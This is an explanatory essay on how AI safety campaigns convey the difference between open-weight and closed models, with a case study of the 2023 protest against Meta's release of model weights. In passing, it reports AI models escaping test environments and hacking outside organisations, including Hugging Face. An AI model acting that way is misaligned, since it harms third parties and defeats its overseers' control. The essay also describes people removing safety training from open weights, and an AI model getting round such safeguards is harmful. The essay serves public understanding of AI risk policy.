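# Explaining technical distinctions to the public in AI safety campaigns: the case of open and closed models

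## What separates open from closed AI models, and which policies turn on it?

AI safety campaigns use protests, lobbying, petitions or advertising to press companies and governments to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. These dangers range from misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to prepare a cyberattack, to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Many of the campaigns' demands are simple enough to fit on a placard, but some depend on a technical point that most people have never encountered. Campaigners then have to decide whether to explain the point, simplify it or leave it out.

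Developers of open AI models publish the finished model for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep it on their own computers and give the public access through an app or a paid connection. This difference determines who can still do something about a model after it turns out to be dangerous.

### Weights, access and safeguards

The core of a trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with numbers that produce gibberish and adjusts them, over huge quantities of text, until the model predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Programmers don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can yet read them like code to work out what the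 model will do. The file is very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing the model's weights. People use the model through an app, and businesses can connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. With an open-weight model, users can download the file. In August 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closed, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek led among open-weight models, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

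Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less material than the first round. It can give a model a new skill, tone or set of limits. The first round produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of declining requests. The developer then fine-tunes the base model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and this tuned version is the one most people have used. Some open-weight developers publish both versions. The base model has no trained refusals for anyone to remove, so the statement "this model refuses dangerous requests" may be true only of the tuned version.

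Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, can therefore be built into the weights or applied around them. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is copied with the file. Monitoring, automatic filters and bans on abusive users operate on the developer's machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that these outer measures require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. People who have the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers deliberately removed the safety training.

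| After release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can screen requests on its own servers | The developer sees only the copy it hosts itself |
| Block a user | The developer can close the account | A blocked user can run a private copy |
| Patch a fault | The developer can change the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep the fault |
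| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Inspect the weights | Only the developer and people it admits | Anyone |
| Adapt the model | Outsiders can go as far as the developer allows | Anyone with the skill and hardware |
| Run it privately | No: requests go to the developer or its hosting partner | Yes, on the user's own machines |

The table covers most of the argument about open release. The supplier of an open-weight model cannot change or retire the copies that others hold. This helps a hospital that has built a service on the model, and AISI counts it among the benefits, but it also means that no one can take the model away from a criminal.

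A campaign that uses "closed" to mean "safe" tells its audience something false. The closed column lists powers that a developer may use badly or late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both develop closed models, disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

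### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are too few categories to describe access to AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels models in its database as unreleased, available through an API, open-weight with restrictions on use (such as Google's Gemma 4), or open-weight without restrictions (such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6). Alibaba has released some Qwen models with unrestricted weights and offers others only through an API, so it makes little sense to call the company "open" or "closed".

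The labels also leave out staged access, in which a developer gives a few chosen users access before everyone else, or instead of them. Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities. Petropoulos and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement for weights, in which developers of the most capable systems might give the file only to verified users, for approved purposes. They admit that this would need careful new design. Its security would also depend on the least careful person with a copy.

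Licences restrict the use of open weights less than they appear to. A developer can publish weights on the condition that nobody uses them for weapons, for example, but to enforce that condition it has to find out who broke it and take them to court. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. They conclude that governments should give more attention to what people can technically do with the weights than to what the licence permits.

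Open-source software comes with its code and the right to change and redistribute it, and the Open Source Initiative has set similarly full standards for AI. Most "open" AI models don't meet them. Their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. These models are more precisely called "open-weight". Özcan and colleagues separate concerns about transparency from concerns about misuse. The missing data and code limit transparency but hardly matter for misuse, because the weights are what allow a stranger to repurpose the model.

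The press uses both "open-weight" and "open-source", sometimes for the same product. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, clearly explains that opening the weights lets the public download, inspect and modify the trained parameters, but also calls the new models open-source. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) warns readers that open-weight models differ from truly open source software, but describes weights as "rules" that govern how a system behaves, when they are numbers learned in training. These are careful reporters with several hundred words available, which suggests how hard it is to explain the distinction on a placard.

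### The argument over open release

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published the most prominent recent case for openness, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, is that too few people will hold it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argues that a sole owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, whereas wide access would let people find and fix weak points everywhere, and defenders would generally have more computing power than attackers to use with the same models. The worst outcome on this view is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, because no other system could then check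 it.

Meta has a commercial interest here, though neither that nor the timing of the essay makes the argument wrong. Nolan notes that the company has been trying to regain ground after its models fell short of its rivals'. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

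A more serious difficulty is that most of the argument supports wide access, which does not require open weights. Meta could give a free assistant to billions of people without releasing any weights, and a good part of the Meta essay describes roughly that. On open release, Meta commits only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The essay also promises a private mode in which Meta could not see what a user does. That would be a closed service that Meta had given up monitoring, though it could still patch the model or switch it off.

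Open weights let people use a model without the developer's permission. AISI's list of benefits is useful because AISI's work is to look for dangers. According to AISI, organisations can keep their data in-house, adapt a model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and do safety research that requires the weights, including some of AISI's own. Petropoulos and colleagues add that start-ups, teachers and governments get tools they would otherwise lack.

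An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because, as Business Standard reports, closed models restrict use for cybersecurity. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, sees the episode as evidence that open models can protect others on a far larger scale. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, saying that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week. Both can be right, since a well-staffed technology company is better able than a hospital to use a new defensive tool at short notice.

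The case for restriction starts from the table's row on withdrawal. AISI says that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. On biology, Zuckerberg notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he proposes that developers adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is at least workable for a closed model, but with an open-weight model the adjustment applies only to the next release and leaves every existing copy unchanged. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, although they also say that, as of mid-2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They also worry that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard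 tests often miss the change.

Much then depends on how much danger a release adds to what already exists. In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, for more testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than models already available, and published it. That is a sensible way to judge a single release. Petropoulos and colleagues object that every model published on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison, and that no outsider oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

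Differences in how developers handle risk can support either side of the debate. The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* contrasts Anthropic, which in 2025 flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, with DeepSeek, whose open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor guide to that kind of risk, as the report partly acknowledges. But if the comparison holds even roughly, it supports common standards for all developers and suggests that one company's restraint achieves little without them.

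### How far open models trail, and what they add to the risk

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about three months.

Hacking is the most closely studied ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts the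 newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capability. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

A lag in months can also mislead, because it depends on how fast the leading models have been improving. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat them. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The analysis *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also that private tests may overstate it, because testers often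 run open models through outside hosts that can degrade them. A leaflet should probably be no more exact than "about half a year".

On the added risk, there is strong evidence of what the models can do but little evidence of actual harm. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, and Kimi K3 assisted with offensive hacking tasks without refusing. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. In a report of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and its results cover only hacking, not biology.

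AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time when defenders can prepare by using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This claim is more modest and better supported than the claim that open models are dangerous.

### Policies that depend on the distinction

The most direct example is the Trump administration's voluntary programme in which developers submit their most advanced models for government testing. At a closed meeting on 4 August 2026, officials told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt. Both The Business Times, in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, and The Straits Times attribute this to unnamed sources. The Straits Times put China in its headline, so a reader who did not know what "open-weight" meant could easily have mistaken the exemption for a concession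 to China. The Business Times describes an exemption for open-weight models in general and names Nvidia's and Meta's as examples.

The exemption looks odd beside the table above, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But a voluntary American programme has little influence over Chinese developers, and officials said they wanted to encourage domestic open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Some officials have considered restricting open-weight models themselves. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes such restrictions, and Zuckerberg argues specifically against limiting access to foreign open-weight models.

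The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, as the Act defines it. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasizes early safeguards and documentation because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. Özcan and colleagues would go further and tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In California, open models became one of the main points of dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill.

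Campaigns face the same problem when they draft demands. "Developers must be able to shut down a dangerous model" is an ordinary engineering requirement for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it amounts to a ban on publishing the weights, even if the campaign didn't intend one. "Test before release" applies to both kinds, while "monitor for misuse" can be applied to an open-weight model only where someone hosts it as a service. One attraction of calling for a stop to building more powerful models is that the demand doesn't require the distinction.

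Other technical distinctions put campaigners in a similar position:

- Present models against future ones. A campaign may tolerate the open-weight models of today and fear those of two years from now. Slogans tend to drop the tense, and listeners may then hear a warning about the chatbot on their phone.
- Narrow AI against general AI. Biohub, the research organisation that Zuckerberg started with Priscilla Chan, publishes open models of cells and proteins for use in science. Even among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. A demand to restrict "open AI models" covers all of these unless it says otherwise.
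- Behaviour in a test against behaviour in use. Success on a simulated network without defenders is weaker evidence than a break-in at a real bank, and yet some models have attacked real organisations in the course of a test. "An AI hacked a company" and "an AI hacked a company during a test" can both be true of the same event, and they leave a reader with different ideas of what happened.

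## What happened when campaigners protested against Meta's release of model weights?

On 29 September 2023, 25 people gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to ask the company to stop publishing the weights of its AI models. The organiser, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a 2024 interview with The Inside View, she says she had turned to AI only in April 2023, when polls showed strong public support for regulating it, and had never run a protest before. She and her readers argued publicly over the wording in the days before the protest, and their exchanges show which parts of the message caused trouble and what she did about them.

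beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* reproduces the opening of an article on the protest in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which gives the background. Meta had let researchers have its first LLaMA models in February 2023, and within weeks somebody leaked the weights online. OpenAI and Google were offering their language models only through an API. In July Meta went further and made the successor, Llama 2, free to the public for research and commercial use, as Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, reported. The licence came with conditions, though. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, wrote on the same day that they would freeze out competitors.

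### The announcement

Elmore (2023) announced the protest on 19 September in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. She called Meta's most advanced models "fundamentally unsafe", arguing that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety measures, and warned that later models would have more dangerous capabilities. She wanted Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harms caused by its AIs. In a point she later deleted, she also told Meta to stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community", because the Open Source Initiative did not accept the Llama models as open source.

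Of these demands, only the one about weights requires technical knowledge. It is also the only one Meta couldn't claim to have met already, since any company will say it takes risks seriously.

The narrow demand appealed to some people who would not have marched for a broader one. Matthew Barnett commented under the announcement that he planned to come, although he was vaguely against trying to stop AI development and didn't think the Llama models were dangerous yet. He wanted to challenge the idea that developers make a model safe by making its original weights safe, since users can easily change them. Greg Colbourn replied that opposition to open-sourcing the most advanced AI could unite a broader coalition. Others questioned whether Meta was the right target. A commenter called Prometheus argued that Meta at least lagged behind, while three rivals talked about safety and raced ahead.

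### What readers corrected

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a reply that received more votes than the announcement itself. He objected, among other things, to the word "unsafe". Current models, he wrote, were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones that most people in AI safety worried about, and outsiders might conclude that the protest was about chatbots saying bad things. He advised Elmore to protest against the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able to do. She answered that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be more so. Ngo thought she was using the word in two very different senses. He added that if the warnings about present models turned out to be false, people would still associate them with the movement in five or ten years, when it was asking for laws. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public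 would notice the difference, which started a wider argument about how precise a campaign needs to be.

Elmore left "fundamentally unsafe" in the forum post, but the press notice, which survives as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), has the headline "Sharing model weights is fundamentally unsafe". This applies the phrase to the policy instead of the models, much as Ngo had suggested, though it is unclear whether his comment prompted the change. The new wording is more accurate than "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe", but readers have to know what model weights are to understand it.

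Ngo also objected to the point about free-riding, because the protesters were accusing Meta of not being open enough while demanding that it become less open. He feared that this accusation might be the only part to reach the headlines. Elmore said she had meant that people think well of "open source" because of the history of open-source software, and that Meta was enjoying that goodwill for something different, on terms that arguably restricted competition. Ngo replied that her own preferred policy was much further from open source than Meta's.

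Ben West defended Elmore with an analogy. If Meta falsely claimed that its models were curing cancer, critics could fairly object to the goodwill it gained, even if their own policy would cure no cancer either. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta then promised to start curing cancer, onlookers would think it had responded sensibly, and would be baffled when the protesters returned a week later to complain that Meta was making things worse. West found this persuasive, and Elmore seems to have as well. On 27 September she wrote that the point was confusing and "maybe too subtle for a protest", and she removed it from the post that day for that reason. She later said that the organisers had taken it out wherever they could.

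I think Byrnes's test is the most useful idea in the thread. The deleted point was consistent with the rest of the announcement, because a company can take undeserved credit for openness and also be too open. But people read a complaint on a placard as a demand, and Meta could have met this one by publishing its training data and dropping its licence conditions.

The remaining correction concerned a plain error by Elmore, who had written as though Llama 2 came with safety measures that users then removed. A reader on a second forum where the announcement appeared pointed out that this was misleading, because Meta had also published base models, which have no safety training to remove. Elmore admitted that she had not realised this. She still thought it important that people could undo safety training, but she promised to mention the base model where possible and asked Meta for a copy of Llama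 2 to see what it offered.

The promise was kept in the press notice, which mentions both that users can strip out the safety training and that Meta had released a version without any. The forum post still mentions only the removal of safety training. Accuracy helped the campaign here, because it is simpler to accuse Meta of publishing a model with no safety training than of publishing one whose training an expert can undo. However, another reader argued that the tuned models were more dangerous because they are easier to direct towards a particular goal.

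### The protest and its coverage

Elmore timed the protest for four in the afternoon so that protesters could talk to Meta employees on their way home. They also gave employees copies of a research paper from GovAI, a group that studies how to govern AI. A grantmaker in the field later praised this as the kind of thing that could start productive thinking inside the company. Handing out the paper made sense because it could include qualifications that wouldn't fit on a placard, and Meta's employees were better able than most passers-by to follow them. It is not known what the employees thought of the paper.

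The signs were much blunter. According to DailyAI, a technology news site, one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". It used Meta's preferred term as a verb, days after Elmore had given up trying to explain that the term didn't fit. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, carried a sign that said "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else would fit on a sign that he could fully endorse.

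Elmore recalls in The Inside View that the press took much more interest than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta, and the protest gave them a chance to say them. They asked her how it fitted with other ways the company had annoyed people.

The coverage in the technology press was better than Ngo had feared. IEEE Spectrum explained accurately what weights are and what people can do with them. It quoted the protesters' phrase "irreversible proliferation" in its headline and also gave the opposing view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. But it wrote that Meta had released the Llama 2 weights "without any restrictions", which is hard to reconcile with Robison's fine print. Elmore's deleted point would have corrected that. This hardly mattered for her demand, because licence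 terms do little to stop misuse.

DailyAI's article quoted the forum announcement's claim that Meta's models are "fundamentally unsafe", which Ngo had asked Elmore to change, but replaced the next sentence with three dots. The omitted sentence gave the reason for the claim, which was that Meta had published the weights and anyone could therefore remove the safety measures. The article did include an explanation further down, where Elmore called releasing weights "a dangerous policy" that would become more dangerous as models grew more powerful.

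Supporters of open models raised objections that deserved an answer. According to DailyAI, they argued that open release democratises the technology and earns trust through transparency. DailyAI ended its article by doubting that a select few should control AI. Elmore recalls that the open-source machine learning community was "pretty nasty".

### How people misread the message

A few weeks later, the forum user jacobjacob brought Elmore and Miles together to discuss whether protests were a good idea, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Elmore said her core message was "Meta, don't share your model weights". She had thought this was simple and clear, and had provided places where people could read the full argument, but the amount of confusion astonished her. Some people disliked the activist tone, while others found the message too technical.

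The announcement gave grounds for both complaints, though they seem to conflict. "Take AI risks seriously" is ordinary protest language, while "irreversible proliferation of model weights" sounds like the wording of a nuclear arms treaty. Readers who already knew about weights might have found the slogans crude, and those who didn't would have got stuck on the word "weights". Making the whole text plainer or more exact would have satisfied only one of these groups.

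The strangest misreading came from someone on Twitter, who implied that Elmore was racist because she was supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. She had said nothing of the kind, and she doubted that the reading was in good faith. She concluded that in a charged argument people will use anything in a message that they can turn against it. The accusation was unfair, but the announcement did leave an assumption unexplained. If Meta's decision to publish was dangerous, then presumably other people couldn't easily get an equally good model elsewhere. Leaving this out was reasonable in 2023, but a campaign that named only Meta would look incomplete now that Chinese companies lead among open-weight models.

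Another misreading came up on X, formerly Twitter, where users can propose corrections to other people's posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) includes a proposed note saying that the protest was "not against open source in general" but against Meta's decision to open-source AI models. The note's writer evidently believed that readers were confusing the two. The entry's only rating, from November, marked the note as unhelpful and unnecessary.

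### The return to "Pause AI"

Elmore had been calling for a pause in AI development before the Meta protest, and she went back to that afterwards, in large part because of how fellow campaigners reacted. In the second forum's discussion of the announcement, evidently before the protest, she was already calling the protest an experiment. She said that the point about irreversible release was harder to get across than she had expected, and that even knowledgeable people needed a lot of explanation. She expected to focus the next several events on the pause.

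One reason was that a pause would address every harm from AI, so people with different motives can support it, whereas the release of weights is a single issue. But a broad slogan also loses people such as Barnett, who would march against open release but did not want a pause.

Elmore also thought that "Pause AI" worked better when people misunderstood it. In the dialogue that jacobjacob arranged, she said that when people misunderstand messages about making AI safe, the messages can seem to advocate the opposite of what the speaker intends. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes a Wired report of an example from a London demonstration in May 2024. About 20 members of PauseAI, an international campaign group, tried the chant "What do we want? Safe AI! When do we want it?" and hesitated, because answering "now" would have been a call for AI. Someone suggested "Later?" before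 they settled on "Pause AI", which they could demand immediately.

Elmore's third reason was that a pause would shift the burden of proof. She wanted developers to have to show that a system is safe before they go ahead, rather than campaigners having to show that it is dangerous. "Meta, don't share your model weights" is a weaker demand in this respect, since it leaves Meta free to build whatever it likes.

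The slogan "Pause AI" was also misunderstood. In the dialogue, Elmore faced the objection that it might sound like a call to halt all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. She replied that she thought she did mean pausing development and deployment. A few months later, in The Inside View, she defined the pause as an indefinite, global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already existed. She also complained that the blogger Scott Alexander had caused her a lot of problems by introducing the term "surgical pause", meaning a short pause at a carefully chosen moment, because people kept asking why she didn't want that instead. PauseAI has since deleted "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. These corrections concerned how long a pause should last and what it should cover, and a listener who missed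 them would still know roughly what the campaigners wanted.

The first test of the change was a protest in a San Francisco park on 21 October 2023, one of several around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. It drew less media attention than Elmore had hoped for. She wondered whether the novelty had worn off or whether people found it easier to understand a protest at a company's door than a gathering about a summit in another country. Partly for the second reason, she chose OpenAI for her next protest. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* describes about a dozen people calling for a pause outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in May 2024. The campaign still targeted a company but had dropped its technical demand.

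PauseAI's later public messages have mostly concerned building AI. In its statement, PauseAI asks governments for a treaty that would pause "the training of the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI US, the separate organisation that Elmore was setting up in 2024, received a recommended grant of $200,000 in May 2026 to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe", according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told marchers in London in February 2026, whose worries ranged from labour to art, that they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down".

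None of these messages settles whether developers may publish weights. A pause on training would make the question less pressing, but a company could still publish a model it had already trained. The question became a political issue in July 2026, when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter defending open weights, whose signatories included Meta and Microsoft. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes people "grumbling" that perhaps somebody should ban such models, mainly because AI had become so good at hacking. A slogan about slowing down gives its supporters little guidance on which side to take.

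### Meta afterwards, and the limits of one case

Meta did not change course in the months after the protest. In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that the company would try to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. In August 2026, Meta promised to resume open releases, which implies that it had interrupted them. Nolan called the return a "strategy shift" that might set Meta apart from its closed rivals and win it political support. There is no sign that the 25-person protest on Howard Street influenced any of these decisions.

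That is a harsh standard for a first protest. A comment in another copy of the announcement thread, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, had suggested that a protest of a dozen people or fewer would still be a success if the organisers learned from it and got into the news, and they did both.

The protest is useful evidence of how people can misread a campaign's wording, but much weaker evidence of how common each misreading was. Nobody in the forum threads predicted the accusation of racism, and the error about base models came to light only because Elmore had shown a draft to people who knew the subject. Most of what we know about the confusion comes from Elmore's memory of people who wrote to her or about her, and such people tend to be the annoyed ones. The commenters who shaped the text were mostly insiders with strong views on AI, and no one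 appears to have asked passers-by what they thought the protest was for.

Neither the confusion in September nor the quieter protest in October shows whether "Pause AI" was a better or worse message, because the slogan, target, location and novelty all changed between the two protests. To isolate the effect of the wording, a campaign would have to show different wordings of the same demand to similar groups of people and ask each group what it understood.

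## Does a simpler message have to be a less accurate one?

When campaigners cut a technical point down to a slogan, they usually call this simplifying, but they may be doing any of four different things, not all of which make the message less accurate. A campaign's accuracy depends on how its audience will understand a sentence as well as on the sentence's literal meaning.

### Four ways to simplify

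One fairly full statement of the worry about open-weight models is too long for a placard: "Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so publishing weights will become more dangerous as models improve."

A campaigner who leaves out detail might say, "Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights." This is one part of the full statement, so it is true if the full statement is. That holds only when the campaigner deletes a whole claim. Deleting a qualification makes a claim stronger, which can make it false. "People with the right skills and hardware can remove the safeguards" is true, but "Anyone can remove the safeguards" is false if taken literally.

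Another method is to make a broader claim, such as "Companies should not release powerful AI until they can show that it is safe." This covers closed models too and needs no explanation of weights. It may well be true, but the worry about weights isn't enough to establish it. Matthew Barnett, who planned to join the Meta protest without wanting a pause, accepted the narrower point about weights but not the broader claim. A campaigner who makes the broader claim needs to believe it and have separate reasons for it.

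A campaigner can also replace the claim with a related one, such as "We can't trust Big Tech with AI." Many people who have never heard of weights might agree. But they could reasonably conclude that technology companies should publish their models so that a few firms don't control them. That is close to Zuckerberg's argument, so people could share the campaign's opinion of Meta and still oppose its demand.

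Finally, the short version can be false. "Open AI models have no safeguards" is false because many of them come with refusal training. A campaign could instead say "People can strip the safeguards from open AI models", which is true and almost as easy to understand.

In the dialogue that jacobjacob arranged between Holly Elmore and Rob Miles, Elmore argued that a campaign gives up specificity, not correctness, since less specific statements "can still be true or clear". That is a good defence of omitting details such as how many years a pause should last. "Pause AI" doesn't specify this, but leaving it out implies nothing false. It is more of a problem that the slogan doesn't specify which AI to pause. A few months later, Elmore defined the pause as applying only to AI more advanced than what already existed, so the slogan, read literally, asks for more than she wanted.

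### The case for blunt messages

Tyler Johnston argued for blunt messages in the comments under Elmore's announcement of the Meta protest. He guessed that most people would not notice the difference between calling a company's models unsafe and calling its policy on models unsafe. Either way, they would remember roughly that the company's AI work was bad, which he thought was all a campaign needed to pressure the company. Precision would matter later, when campaigners negotiated with the company or helped draft a law. He had seen this work in animal advocacy, where protests with vague messages had won quite detailed policies.

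Johnston's experience deserves some weight, but his argument also supports using the accurate sentence. If most people can't tell the two sentences apart, the accurate one will work just as well on them, and it avoids annoying the few who can. Bluntness has an advantage only where the accurate wording is longer or harder to follow. That was true of the protest's demand about "model weights", but not of the choice between "unsafe models" and "an unsafe policy".

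*You Get About Five Words*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason why accurate wording is so often too long. The more people a message has to reach, the fewer words it can contain. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every working day can convey about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read 200,000 words, or about four books. A thousand people might share the contents of one blog post, and with many thousands "you have about five words". The author warns that the numbers are made up or "sketchily sourced", and the last one is clearly not a law, since large employers coordinate far more people with far more words, although they can pay and train them.

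The limit applies to what a whole crowd has in common, so a campaign can still tell some people more. One reader of the essay wrote that the difficulty is to build longer ideas whose five-word versions "can do a reasonable substitute job when needed". So a useful standard for a slogan is that someone who hears nothing else should end up supporting roughly what they would have supported after reading the whole argument. Length was not the main trouble at Meta's office, since "Don't release model weights" is only four words long and the difficult word is "weights".

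Elmore's own defense, which she gave to Miles, is that people who hear "Pause AI" draw a more general lesson than the policy itself. They conclude that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution which doesn't involve building more of it, and that they can support that solution. She was answering the objection that it feels almost dishonest to shout for a policy that the speaker thinks has at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Her reply helps a speaker who doubts the details of a pause, but not one who doubts whether there should be a pause at all, because that doubt applies to the general lesson too.

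The three of them also tried adding a word. "Pause Frontier AI" and "Pause God-like AI" would both have made clear that the demand didn't cover simpler systems. Elmore wanted to avoid anything too technical and rather liked "God-like", but she worried that some people would object that an AI can never be like a god. She said more qualifiers can confuse people who "basically have the right idea to start". One of the others replied that the issue might be whether they do have the right idea.

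Qualifiers can also create loopholes. One commenter on the dialogue compared building advanced AI to taking an unsafe flight home to see one's family. Another replied that narrow AI would then be like texting them, and that it would be foolish to give up texting because the plane is dangerous. The first commenter answered that people will try to get around any AI policy, so a demand should give them as little to exploit as possible. For example, if a pause exempts narrow AI, a developer could present a very capable general system as a narrow one that happens to be good at many things. The commenters disagreed mainly about how valuable narrow AI is, and different wording would not resolve that.

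A last argument for blunt slogans is that nobody expects a protest sign to cover everything, so a simple sign misleads no one. A commenter in the same discussion supported this by citing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who treated statements as moves in "language games" with different rules for different occasions. The argument seems partly right, since people who see "Pause AI" will guess that its author has more to say. But they can't guess whether the pause would cover the software that reads their X-rays. The commenter also wanted campaigns to raise their standards, and saw a danger in taking the argument too far.

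PauseAI tries to combine simplicity with accuracy in its *Communication Strategy* for volunteers. The document tells them to use simple language, because jargon makes people lose interest and many of the people they want to reach are not native English speakers. It also tells them to emphasise uncertainty by saying that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon, rather than that AI will take over or will reach human level in a certain number of years. It tells them not to spread rumours, because the group needs to keep its credibility.

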